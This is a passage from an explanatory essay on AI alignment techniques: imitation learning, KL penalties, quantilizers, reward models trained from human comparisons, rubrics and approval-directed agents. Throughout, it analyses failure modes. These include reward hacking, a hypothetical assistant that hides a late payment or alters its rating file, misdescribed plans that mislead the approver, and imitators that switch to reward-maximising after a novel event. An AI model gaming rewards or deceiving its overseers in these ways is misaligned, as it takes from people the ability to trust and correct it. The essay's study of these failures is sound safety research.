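David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, bases his objection on the order in which an imitator learns things. Human decisions involve planning, so a flexible learner that prefers simple explanations should learn some form of planning. But it won't learn exactly the human form, so it might end up pursuing the wrong goals.

Cohen first thought Krueger meant that the imitator would plan like a human towards slightly inhuman goals, which Cohen didn't think would be catastrophic. Krueger clarified that he was worried about *superhuman* planning, because "find the best way to achieve this" is presumably a simpler rule than "find the sort of way a person would think of".

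Cohen replied that the examples would quickly rule this out. A Bayesian predictor assigns a probability to each possible explanation of its data, including a superhuman planner for every possible goal. Most of these planners would try to take over the world or do something similarly drastic, which the people in the examples don't do. Suppose the predictor initially assigns a million times more probability to a superhuman planner than to a human-like one, but each recorded action is only half as likely under the superhuman planner. After 20 actions the two are about equally likely, and after 40 the human-like planner is about a million times more likely.

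Krueger thought this was a very good argument but wasn't sure it settled the matter, because a neural network doesn't weigh all explanations at once. He pictured it discovering general rules in sudden steps and memorising whatever didn't yet fit. It might discover planning first and only later learn that human planning is limited and full of shortcuts, which would leave a dangerous period in between. He also acknowledged that an imitator's mistakes might be fairly harmless.

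In their later paper, Cohen and Hutter answer that training selects explanations by how well they fit the data. If a small change would turn superhuman planning into human planning, an advanced learner will probably make that change. But Krueger was worried about the middle of training, and this answer only covers the end. In ordinary imitation training, a half-trained planner can do little harm, because a program compares its outputs with the examples and doesn't carry them out. The danger is that someone will use the system too early, and Krueger's account gives designers no obvious way to tell when it has passed this stage.

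### The cost of an accurate imitation

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, doubted that people could build an accurate enough imitator before someone built a dangerous goal-directed system. In an exchange with Cohen, he argued that safe imitations of humans are a much smaller target than human-level AI in general, and need more specific and expensive data. A goal-directed system can model people in only as much detail as its goal requires. An imitator must also copy their memory lapses and odd associations, because nobody knows which parts of a human mind it can safely simplify.

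Cohen thought that acting in the world and imitating people were about equally hard. A system that acts in the world has to model the people in it, and an imitator has to model people who themselves have a model of the world. The imitator only needs to predict people in the situations they actually meet, while a planner must also predict how they would react to plans it rejects. He conceded that chess, and to a lesser extent driving, requires far less understanding of people than imitation does. But he thought that taking over the world would require a good model of how people reason strategically, including what would make them suspicious.

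Dai also argued that a safe imitator has to model human values accurately, while a dangerous planner only needs to know that people would probably oppose it. Cohen replied that a moderate error about human values would do little damage, because a model would have to be very wrong to represent a person as completely indifferent to human life.

Dai also worried that people themselves may not be safe in extreme circumstances. An employer who could run a thousand copies of herself day and night would have powers that no person has had. Even if the copies are perfect, her old letters are weak evidence of how she would use those powers.

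### Whether an imitator can go on learning

A copy of someone's behaviour may not include their ability to learn. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes this case in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026). He imagines a program that teaches itself the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, while a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, learns to predict its moves. He then imagines freezing the transformer's weights and letting it play on. Byrnes asks whether the transformer would keep improving over the next ten million moves until it found strategies it had never been shown, as the original program would.

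He thinks it won't. An ideal imitator that considered every possible program would find the teacher's learning program and run it, but training a transformer can only find the fixed network that comes closest. With its weights frozen, that network would have to use temporary activity alone to reproduce what the teacher did by changing its own weights millions of times. Byrnes expects the same with people. He thinks a model may be good at imitating Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, but can't imitate Joe spending years building a field that isn't in the training data.

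One commenter replied that a language model can write notes to itself. Byrnes answered with another thought experiment, which nobody has run. Someone removes all traces of linear algebra from a model's training data, then gives the model the textbooks to read. In Byrnes's view, the model must make sense of the books afresh, in a fixed number of layers, each time it produces a word. It can't grasp the later concepts without the earlier ones, so its notes are just more pages that it doesn't understand. The commenter disagreed, because a written word carries the result of the last layer back to the first, so a long series of notes allows many more successive steps. Further training might also teach a model to write explanations that its own early layers can use.

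Others blamed the transformer rather than imitation. A network that rewrites a very large memory at every step could in principle store another learner's changing weights. Byrnes accepted this but doubted that training would ever find such a solution. One commenter built a small example, a network with a memory that copied a standard method for choosing between slot machines. It trained on runs of 50 choices and kept learning until the hundredth. This is evidence against the strongest version of Byrnes's claim, though that method only has to track how often each machine has been tried and how often it has paid out.

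Another commenter cited an experiment in which an imitator seemed to outdo its teacher. Byrnes suspected that the imitator had also seen the teacher's later and better games, and the commenter agreed that the graph didn't rule this out. Byrnes suggests testing this by ending the recordings well before the teacher reaches its best and checking whether the imitator becomes better than the play it saw.

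An imitator could also change its weights whenever new demonstrations arrive. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher receives an expert's demonstration, and training moves the student towards the teacher's predictions on the student's own attempts. The model can learn new skills this way, but someone has to demonstrate them first. Some researchers expect broader progress soon. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, predicted that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

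If designers add a separate learning method to an imitator, the result is only partly an imitator. Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't cover the added method, so designers would need another reason to trust it. One of Byrnes's critics hoped to avoid this with better algorithms that imitate people for longer, and so copy how they learn as well as what they do.

### Human behaviour as a limit

Designers who want an agent to be more capable than imitation would make it can let it pursue a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what they want, and penalise it for straying from ordinary behaviour. Taylor and colleagues use the term *error tolerance* for research on avoiding serious harm even when the stated objective is partly wrong. With this penalty, designers need only a rough description of how a normal attempt would look, not a specification of what the agent should achieve.

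Let R be the proxy reward and let the *base policy* be the existing policy that the agent should stay near. For a language model, this is usually the model as it was before reward training. The agent maximises

E[R] − β KL(agent‖base)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy gives each action x the probability

optimum(x) = base(x) exp( R(x)/β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms to get R(x) = β ln( optimum(x)/base(x) ) + β ln Z, and put this into the objective:

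E[R] − β KL(agent‖base) = β ln Z − β KL(agent‖optimum)

The agent can't change Z, so it does best when its divergence from the optimum is zero. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives this equivalence for β = 1. The penalised agent is therefore also minimising its distance from a reference that nobody wrote down and that combines human behaviour with the reward.

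Suppose the charity's assistant earns a reward in proportion to the money each letter brings in: 1 for an honest letter, 2 for an exaggerated one and 10 for one that invents an emergency. The base policy writes these letters with probabilities of 90%, 9.99% and 0.01%, respectively.

| | Honest | Exaggerated | Invented emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% |
| β = 2 | 83.8% | 15.3% | 0.8% |
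| β = 1 | 45.4% | 13.7% | 40.9% |
| β = 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 99.98% |

The penalty works at β = 2 but fails completely at β = 0.5. The right strength depends on the size of the reward for the worst action, which designers may not know in advance. Only an action with a base probability of exactly zero is ruled out regardless of its reward.

### Choosing at random from the best one per cent

Jessica Taylor proposed a limit that doesn't depend on the size of the reward. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, gives the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. Her alternative to maximising, the *quantilizer*, ranks the actions of the base policy by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. If q = 1, it imitates the base policy. As q shrinks towards zero, it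 comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring action the base policy could take.

The quantilizer's guarantee follows from its definition. Actions in the top fraction have 1/q times their base probability, one at the boundary may have less, and the rest have none. So for every action x,

quantilizer(x) ≤ base(x) / q

Let c(x) be the harm that action x does, which is never less than zero. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all actions gives

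expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of the base policy) / q

If a base policy has an expected harm of one in a million, a quantilizer built from it with q = 0.01 has an expected harm of at most one in ten thousand. The worst case occurs when all the harmful actions are in the top 1%. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or how highly the proxy scores them.

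The charity's quantilizer, with q = 0.01, invents an emergency in 1% of its letters, and that rate would stay the same even if the reward for inventing one were a million. But the other 99% of its letters exaggerate, because exaggerated letters make up the rest of the top-scoring 1% of letters it samples from. A quantilizer amplifies common faults that raise the score until nearly all its output has them.

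Designers can cap the ratio of each action's probability under a new policy to its probability under the base policy. *When to use quantilization* explains why Taylor's rule earns the highest expected proxy reward possible under such a cap. A limit on KL divergence constrains individual actions much less. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from its base policy. Another agent with the same divergence could choose, about 38% of the time, an action that the base policy takes one time in a million.

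The guarantee requires that c(x) is never negative. Suppose half the base policy's actions do great unintended good and half do equally great harm, so that c(x) averages zero. The quantilizer might pick only the harmful half, yet the bound would still be zero, because it is the average divided by q. The guarantee also covers only a single choice. If an agent quantilizes three decisions separately and the harm depends on their combination, the factor of 100 can apply three times, which turns a one-in-a-million chance of harm into a certainty. Designers therefore have to rank and sample whole plans, which requires a base policy that produces them.

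### When the base policy is only an imitation of people

In practice the base policy is a model that predicts people, not a person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, 2024) shows that this difference can make a KL penalty ineffective. If a person never takes some action and the model takes it once in a thousand times, the model is still close to the person. An agent that matches the model exactly has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the person.

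Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For each explanation, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event, such as the first email to a certain address, and predicts reward-maximising actions from then on. If describing the event and the reward takes 20 extra bits of program, the second explanation starts with at least about a millionth of the first one's probability. Data from before the event can't lower that ratio, because until then the two predict the same actions. An agent that switches to maximising the reward when the event occurs therefore adds at most about 14 nats to its total distance from the imitator, however long it keeps running.

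Cohen had told Krueger that the data would rule out superhuman planners, and they do rule out those that act from the start. The theorem concerns planners that wait before acting. Someone who only samples from the imitator will very rarely see this behaviour, so the theorem is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's view that imitation is safe. But an agent trained for reward can seek the behaviour out. More training data helps extremely slowly, because there will always be simple events that have never happened before. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

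They tested part of the argument using the language model Mixtral as the base policy. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. Another program scored how positive the student's replies were, and that score was the agent's reward. Instead of being penalised for KL divergence, the agent had a fixed budget of it for the whole conversation, either 10 or 20 nats.

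With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half marks. Falling silent used many nats in the first few turns, but once both sides were silent, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none. With 10 nats, the agent did the same thing less reliably. Ten nats corresponds to an event with a probability of e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent was probably further from real people than from the model of them.

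A language model comparing the transcripts preferred the untrained base policy to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. Lengthening the conversation without raising the total budget didn't make the agent behave more normally, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per word.

The experiment is small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which was discarded because the agent had learned too little. It also doesn't test the theorem's claim that the *best* policies for a reward tend to be simple, since silence is simple for other reasons. It does show that an agent can push a predictive model into a simple pattern that people would hardly ever follow, with only a small measured divergence from the model.

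Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation gives it. If the employer would never write a certain letter under one of these explanations, the letter gets a probability of zero. When the true explanation is among the plausible ones, which the designers can make very likely, an agent within a given KL limit of this imitator is also within that limit of the person. Where the explanations disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help, which falls towards zero over time. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator in practice, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. They also expect any such limit to restrict an agent's abilities, though they think it would still allow decently superhuman performance.

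### Rare errors with enormous scores

A KL penalty can also fail with a perfectly trustworthy base policy if the proxy reward is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true value of an action plus an error. The outcome depends on whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

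Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t² under the base policy. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in a hundred million actions. An agent that raises their frequency to once in a thousand actions gains at least 10 in average proxy reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.01. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 actions, it gains at least as much with a KL divergence of about 0.00015. By targeting larger and larger errors, the agent can reach any average proxy reward with as little divergence as it likes. It still acts like the base policy almost all the time, so the true value of its behaviour hardly changes. For such a reward, the formula base × exp(R/β) gives no valid policy, because the normalising constant Z is infinite for every β.

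Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit if the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper limit. Under these conditions, the agent can increase its reward with less penalty by doing better work than by looking for ever larger errors.

To see which case applies in practice, they examined two reward models, programs that score text as a human judge might. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model and 16,000 chatbot texts with the larger one. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random strings. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores, but the base policy was very unlikely to write these. Using one in 1% of answers would move the policy 13 nats away from the base policy and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

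So this failure didn't seem likely to affect those two models. But Kwa and colleagues' reassuring theorem requires errors to be independent of true value, and they think that in practice the errors probably aren't. They also think future rewards may have heavier tails. A reward with a fixed maximum would avoid the problem.

### Comparing situations instead of actions

An ordinary KL penalty compares actions, so it may increase very little when one wrong turn puts a driver on unfamiliar roads for the rest of the journey. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose instead comparing *occupancy measures*, the frequencies of situations and actions that adversarial imitation also tries to match.

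Laidlaw and colleagues start by defining a reasonable proxy. Designers usually choose a score because it correlates with what they want under normal behaviour. In a traffic simulator where a few automated cars travel among human drivers, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys as long as everyone drives normally. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require the proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward under the base policy. They call it *reward hacking* when an agent optimises such a proxy and gets less true reward than the base policy. This happens in the simulator when an agent optimises average speed.

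They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ ( P(x) − Q(x) )² / Q(x)

which punishes large increases in rare events much more heavily. If an agent raises the chance of an event from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the KL divergence is 0.04 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.98. At 1 in 10, they are 0.6 and about 100. The agent in the heavy-tailed example, which paid 0.01 in KL for its errors above 10,000, would pay about 100 in chi-squared.

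With this divergence, designers can guarantee an improvement in a reward that they can't measure. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder, whose standard deviation is √(1 − r²). A change of policy can raise the average of the remainder by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Subtracting this gives

r × (gain in true reward) ≥ (gain in proxy reward) − √(1 − r²) √χ²

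Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy rises by 2. If χ² is 4, the right-hand side is 2 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8, so the true reward must rise by at least 1. If χ² is 16, the right-hand side is −0.4, so the true reward is no longer guaranteed to rise.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood sugar regulation and the training of a language model from human feedback. They estimated the divergence with a discriminator like the one in adversarial imitation. In every environment, penalising differences in occupancy led to more true reward than penalising differences in actions. In some, it was hard to find an action penalty strong enough to prevent reward hacking but weak enough to allow a real improvement on the base policy. Chi-squared divergence was also less sensitive than KL divergence to the strength of the penalty, and often gave better results.

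The researchers could check all this because they had written the true rewards themselves. Designers without the true reward have to estimate r from human judgements of the base policy's behaviour. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on Laidlaw and colleagues' framework, gives the strength of their penalty as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). A designer who overestimates r will therefore make the penalty too weak.

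### Doing nothing as the reference

Designers could avoid collecting human behaviour by using inaction as the reference, because "do nothing" is already a full specification. Taylor and colleagues list the closely related problem of *impact measures*, which is to find penalties that would make a system pursue its goals with few side effects. One natural candidate compares the world after the agent acts with the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing.

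Even using inaction as the reference requires someone to choose a form of inaction that is safe in whatever situation the agent is in. An assistant that does nothing sends no letter, but doing nothing while driving at full speed could mean letting go of the wheel. A safe form of inaction for the car would be slowing down and pulling over.

Comparing worlds also requires a measure of difference. A cure for Parkinson's disease would change millions of lives, so a measure that counts every change penalises the cure along with any damage to the biosphere. Designers could exempt the changes they want, but to list those changes they would have to describe human values again. They could shorten the list by exempting only the task itself, but then the agent would have a reason to prevent welcome side effects too, such as hospital savings from the cure.

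Inaction is more useful as a fallback. Cohen and colleagues' cautious agent stops and asks for help when its explanations of human behaviour conflict, which works as long as waiting is safe and someone is there to answer. But inaction gives an agent no guidance on what to do, so an assistant that minimised only its distance from doing nothing would leave every letter unanswered.

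## Having a person or a learned model judge actions

An assistant that stays close to inaction answers no letters, and one that copies its employer repeats her mistakes. The employer could instead let the assistant draft a reply and then score the draft, which lets her judge a reply without having to supply the right one herself.

Her scores still define a distance. Let A(s, a) be the score she would give action a in situation s. The action's distance from what she wants is the amount by which its score falls short of the best available score:

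d(a) = max A(s, a′) − A(s, a)

The maximum is over all actions a′ open to the assistant. The reference action is the reply she would rate highest, and nobody has to find it in advance. The first term doesn't depend on what the assistant does, so raising the score lowers the distance by the same amount.

### When judging is easier than doing

The approach relies on people being able to recognise good behaviour that they couldn't produce or describe. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assume that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. Evaluation can be easier in that it takes less work or fewer insights.

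Checking a proof fits the assumption well. Suppose a proof has 100 lines, and at each line the author could choose between ten plausible next steps. The author has to find a sequence that works among 10¹⁰⁰ possible ones. The checker only has to confirm, 100 times, that a line follows from the earlier ones. She doesn't need to know how the author found the proof, because everything that determines whether it is correct is on the page.

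Leike and colleagues give yes-or-no questions as an exception to the assumption that evaluating behaviour is easier than producing it. If the employer asks whether a supplier will go bankrupt this year and the assistant answers "yes", she can't judge the answer without working it out herself. They think the assumption holds again if she also asks for an explanation, since people can usually evaluate an explanation more easily than produce one. But a wrong answer can come with a persuasive explanation.

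Judging is even harder when the judge can't see a plan's harm. Suppose the assistant proposes moving the company's records to a cheaper storage firm. While comparing firms, it found evidence that this one sells its customers' data, but the proposal gives only the price and the moving date. The employer approves, and thinking about the proposal for another week wouldn't change her mind.

Christiano gives the example of an AI agent that has to draw an original picture but instead copies an existing one with a few changes. The agent needs only one picture to copy from, while the judge might have to compare the drawing with every existing picture to detect the copying. A judge more intelligent than the agent can therefore still miss the fault, because the agent has information about how it produced the picture. Christiano concludes that the judge must be better informed than the agent about what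 makes the action good.

### Three ways to build a reward from a person

Christiano uses the copied picture to compare three ways of training an agent with help from a wiser overseer. In *direct supervision*, the overseer scores the agent's actions. In *imitation* and *inverse reinforcement learning*, she does the task herself and the agent learns from her behaviour.

Under direct supervision, the overseer won't catch the copy unless she can see how the agent made it. If the agent looked up a picture while drawing, the designers can show her which one. This is much harder if the agent memorised the picture in its weights during training. Christiano suggests training the agent to point out similarities between its drawing and the pictures it learned from, but doing this honestly may lower the agent's score.

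Imitation has a worse form of the same weakness. A discriminator that compares the agent's drawings with the overseer's may also fail to detect the copying. The designers can't help by giving it information about how the agent works, because it is meant to judge each drawing without being told who made it.

Inverse reinforcement learning gets too little information from an overseer who is very good at the task. If she always builds a tall, stable tower quickly, her behaviour gives no evidence about whether a shorter tower is better than an unstable one. She could answer questions about such trade-offs, but the learner would then need a model of how her answers relate to her goals. If the inferred reward is a function that scores behaviour, it is also another judge and has the same difficulty detecting a copied picture. Christiano therefore found direct supervision more promising than inverse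 reinforcement learning, unless someone finds a better way to represent the reward.

### Approving one action at a time

A judge could score a single action, a finished result or a goal for the agent to pursue from then on. Christiano prefers scoring single actions. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he describes an AI system, Arthur, that estimates how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't actually have to rate most of these actions, so he can oversee many such systems at once.

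Judging actions requires less of Hugh than choosing a goal would. A capable agent may pursue a goal in ways nobody foresaw, so to be sure the goal is right, Hugh would in principle have to evaluate every future it could lead to. If the employer tells her assistant to keep suppliers content for ten years, she has to worry about bribes, false promises and anything else that might please a supplier. If she rates letters instead, she can reject the first false promise when she sees it, and she doesn't have to decide what to do about a situation until it arises.

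Hugh still has to think about consequences, because Christiano wants him to rate an action higher if he expects it to turn out better. But he only has to think as far ahead as he can. Arthur acts only in ways that look good to both of them, so Arthur's decisions can't be better than those the less capable of the two would make.

Leike and colleagues want agents that can also find good actions a human wouldn't think of. Their example is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in a game of Go. No human would have recommended the move, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. An approval-directed agent wouldn't play it unless Hugh could come to see its merit, while a judge who looks only at who won can reward it without understanding it. Leike and colleagues therefore have the user evaluate outcomes and leave the agent to work out which of its actions produced them. The user then can't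 object to the means unless they show up in the outcome.

Christiano thinks Hugh's limits are less severe than they look. Hugh can take hours over a decision that Arthur makes in a second. He can rate small steps, such as a chess program's choice of which positions to examine next, rather than its final move. He can also use computers, hindsight and assistants, including other AI systems.

Hugh's ratings also have to reflect how much worse one mistake is than another, much like the weights in an engineer's tracking cost. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur has to decide whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has one of 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0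 to a fatal one and 0.995 to staying put, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur stays put.

### How far a rough idea of approval can go

On Arbital, Christiano uses the term *act-based agents* for approval-directed agents, imitators (which do what the user would tell them to do) and narrow value learners (which do what the user would prefer them to do now). He calls them this because they serve the user's short-term preferences about what the agent does, not a long-term goal.

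Christiano argues that act-based agents can tolerate large errors in their model of the user. An agent needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that its user wouldn't approve of being killed. An agent whose model is roughly right will also tend to ask what to do and avoid manipulating the user, which gives the user a chance to correct the remaining errors. A careless judge should do limited damage for a similar reason. Christiano expects that if Hugh rates actions apathetically, Arthur will behave apathetically too. Hugh would soon notice this, unless he had approved of actions that hid the problem.

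Yudkowsky objected that a predictor might infer from people's choices a rule such as "the human approves of whatever maximises expected utility", with a slightly wrong idea of utility. It might then do something irreversible by following this rule. Christiano answered that this would be a comically bad prediction of the human, and that the dispute is about how hard it is for a machine to notice this.

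Ryan Carey, another commenter, granted that errors might be harmless if the agent chose among the kinds of actions people take. But an agent that searches for the highest-rated action may find a strange one that the model of the user overrates. This seems the stronger objection, because even if the model rated a million ordinary actions correctly, the agent could still choose the one it gets wrong.

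The search could find such errors even in a perfect copy of Hugh. One reader imagined a simulation that shows Hugh a description of every possible action and records his ratings. The reader argued that the search would eventually find a description that brainwashes the simulated Hugh into approving. Someone replied that the search has less opportunity to do this if it compares single actions instead of long sequences, and that Hugh should ideally be smarter than whatever generates the candidates, but conceded that even a simple generator will find actions that Hugh judges badly if the search goes on long enough.

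### Training a judge from comparisons

The employer can't rate every draft that an assistant produces in training, and Arthur needs some way to estimate ratings that Hugh never gave. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this in 2017 by training a neural network to stand in for the person. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more reward from the judge network.
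2. A person watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour. For each pair, they choose the better clip, call them equally good or decline to compare them.
3. The judge network adjusts its rewards to fit all the choices collected so far.

The third step needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues add up the rewards that the network assigns to each moment of a clip. If the sums for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

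exp(R₁) / ( exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) )

With sums of 2 and 1, this is 73%. People sometimes press the wrong button no matter how obvious the answer is, so the researchers assumed a 10% chance of a random response. That changes the prediction to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 71%. Training the judge means minimising log loss on the person's choices, just as a copier of the employer minimises log loss on her decisions. But the judge network imitates her judgements, and the agent works out the behaviour.

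The formula depends only on the difference between the sums, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the result. Comparisons can therefore show that one clip is better than another, but not whether either is good. The researchers chose comparisons anyway because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them.

They also trained several judge networks on different samples of the data and showed people the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. This crude way of choosing questions worsened performance on some tasks.

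Most of the human judges were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. They compared clips of one to two seconds and spent three to five seconds on each pair. In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games with 5,500 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than a standard algorithm trained on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. In Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

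The researchers also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time. Nobody had written a reward for a backflip or shown the robot how to do one. They only judged which of two attempts looked more like a backflip. This is good evidence that judging can replace both a description and a demonstration, although a backflip is easy to recognise and has no consequences that a two-second clip would not show.

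### Written principles and rubrics

Developers of language models adopted the same scheme, using answers instead of clips, and then began to replace the human judges with models. A model that judges text can read instructions, so developers can write down what it should look for.

AI companies publish long documents of this kind, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. A developer can show a judge model a principle from such a document along with two answers, ask which answer fits the principle better, and use the model's choices in place of human comparisons.

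A *rubric* is narrower. It lists criteria for answers to one particular prompt and gives each a weight. If c₁ to cₖ are 1 for each criterion that the answer meets and 0 for the others, and w₁ to wₖ are the weights, the reward can be the weighted share of criteria met:

r = Σ wⱼ cⱼ / Σ wⱼ

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that comparing an answer with a known correct one is a special case of scoring with a rubric, where the only criterion is "matches the reference answer" and its weight is 1. Rubrics with more criteria can be used for prompts that have many good answers.

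Suppose the employer writes a rubric for the supplier who asked for early payment.

| Criterion | Weight | Letter X | Letter Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says clearly whether the company will pay early | 5 | yes | yes |
| Gives a payment date that agrees with the accounts | 3 | yes | yes |
| Is civil | 2 | no | yes |
| Reward | | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Letter X is curt, and the rubric doesn't specify whether that makes it uncivil or merely brief. A judge who thinks it merely brief gives it 1.0. Letter Y is friendly but encloses a rival supplier's confidential prices. The employer would be appalled by Y, but it also gets 1.0 because she didn't think to list confidentiality in the rubric. She could add it, but someone must then decide whether last year's prices still count as confidential.

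A rubric or constitution describes the desired behaviour only partially, and the judge supplies the rest. If the judge scores only the listed criteria, it can't make up for the missing one. If it is also allowed to give an overall verdict, it might notice the enclosed prices, but then the score depends more on the judge's own idea of what makes a good letter and less on what the employer wrote.

Rubrics can also help when a correct answer exists. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, a reward for the final answer alone carries no information about the quality of the reasoning. The survey describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would miss. It also reports work in which combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions gave better results than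 either alone.

Some researchers worry about the shift to model judges because fewer people take part in deciding what counts as good. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely on preferences instead, which risks reducing complex, culturally specific ideas to a choice between two options. It also warns that using models as judges may close off other ways for people to contest the values in a system. The employer can argue with a colleague about whether a letter was civil, but a supplier who gets the letter has no say in how the judge model applies that word.

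### Changing the score and misleading the scorer

An agent that wants a high score may have better ways to get one than doing good work. Researchers call tampering with the source of a reward, instead of earning it, *wireheading*. *Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) separates an easy version of the problem from a hard one.

Suppose the assistant has paid a supplier late and has to report on its week. The employer will read the report and enter a rating in a file. The assistant could report the delay, hide it, or report it and then alter the file. The table shows three ways of scoring each plan.

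| Plan | Number in the file next week | Her opinion of the work next week | Her opinion of the plan today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the delay | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Hide the delay | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Report the delay, then alter the file | 10 | 6 | 0 |

If the assistant aims for the highest number in the file, it alters the file. This is the easy problem, and Demski's solution is to have the agent evaluate possible futures with its current scoring function. If that function measures the employer's opinion, the assistant gains nothing by altering the file.

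But an assistant that aims to please her next week will hide the delay. This is an example of the hard problem, which covers every way of deceiving or manipulating the person whose opinion counts. Demski sees Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar remedy one level up. The present employer judges the plan before the assistant carries it out, so she hasn't been deceived yet and doesn't approve of a plan to deceive her.

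This works only if she knows what the plan is. If the assistant describes hiding the delay as "summarise the week's payments", she may give the plan an 8. The remedy removes the assistant's reason to manipulate her later opinion, but she can still misjudge a plan she doesn't understand.

One critic thought both problems rest on a mistake about reinforcement learning. The critic argued that reward strengthens whatever behaviour led to it, so an agent may come to care about good reports without caring about its rating. Demski agreed that agents don't pursue reward by definition, but he worried that training can't correct an agent that does pursue it, because an agent that accurately predicts what earns reward will always score at least as well as one that aims at good work. The critic replied that an agent that first learned to care about the work might never switch to pursuing reward. Demski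 doubted that the order of learning matters so much, though he thought it might matter more in reinforcement learning than in language models.

A related difficulty is that a judge trained on labelled examples may learn to predict the labels instead of recognising the intended behaviour. Demski imagines teaching a system to recognise bridge-building from examples that people have labelled. The rule "whatever people labelled as bridge-building" fits these labels at least as well as the intended rule, and no further label can separate the two. He suggests asking people about hypothetical cases, including worlds where bridges get built but nobody is there to label them. People would then need explanations of the system's hypotheses that they can understand, and producing those explanations is itself a hard problem.

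### A judge inside the machine

Demski left open two problems with approval-directed agents: how far to trust a learned model of human evaluation, and how such agents could compete with agents that plan ahead. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) develops both.

A real person can't inspect every plan that an AI system considers. Byrnes notes that people going about their day consider several plans a second, or millions a year, and an AI system's plans may be in a form that nobody can read. So the judge has to be a learned model of the person, which may differ from the person. The assistant would then avoid plans that the model of its employer rejects, which might not include all the plans that the real employer would reject.

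The substitute is also limited to what the person knows. An AI system inventing a new technology may consider a plan to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up. A faithful model of the system's supervisor can't rate this plan because she wouldn't know what the phrase means, and making the model more accurate wouldn't help. One commenter suggested rewarding the system for explaining its ideas until the simulated person understood them, since the system must have built any new concept out of older ones.

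Byrnes still thinks the idea could work, because he sees something like it in people. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and Alex takes pride in being honest too. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking well of him, and Hugh might never find out. But as soon as Alex thinks of the trick, he imagines Hugh disapproving, which gives him a reason to drop it. This imagined Hugh takes the employer's place in the last column of the table.

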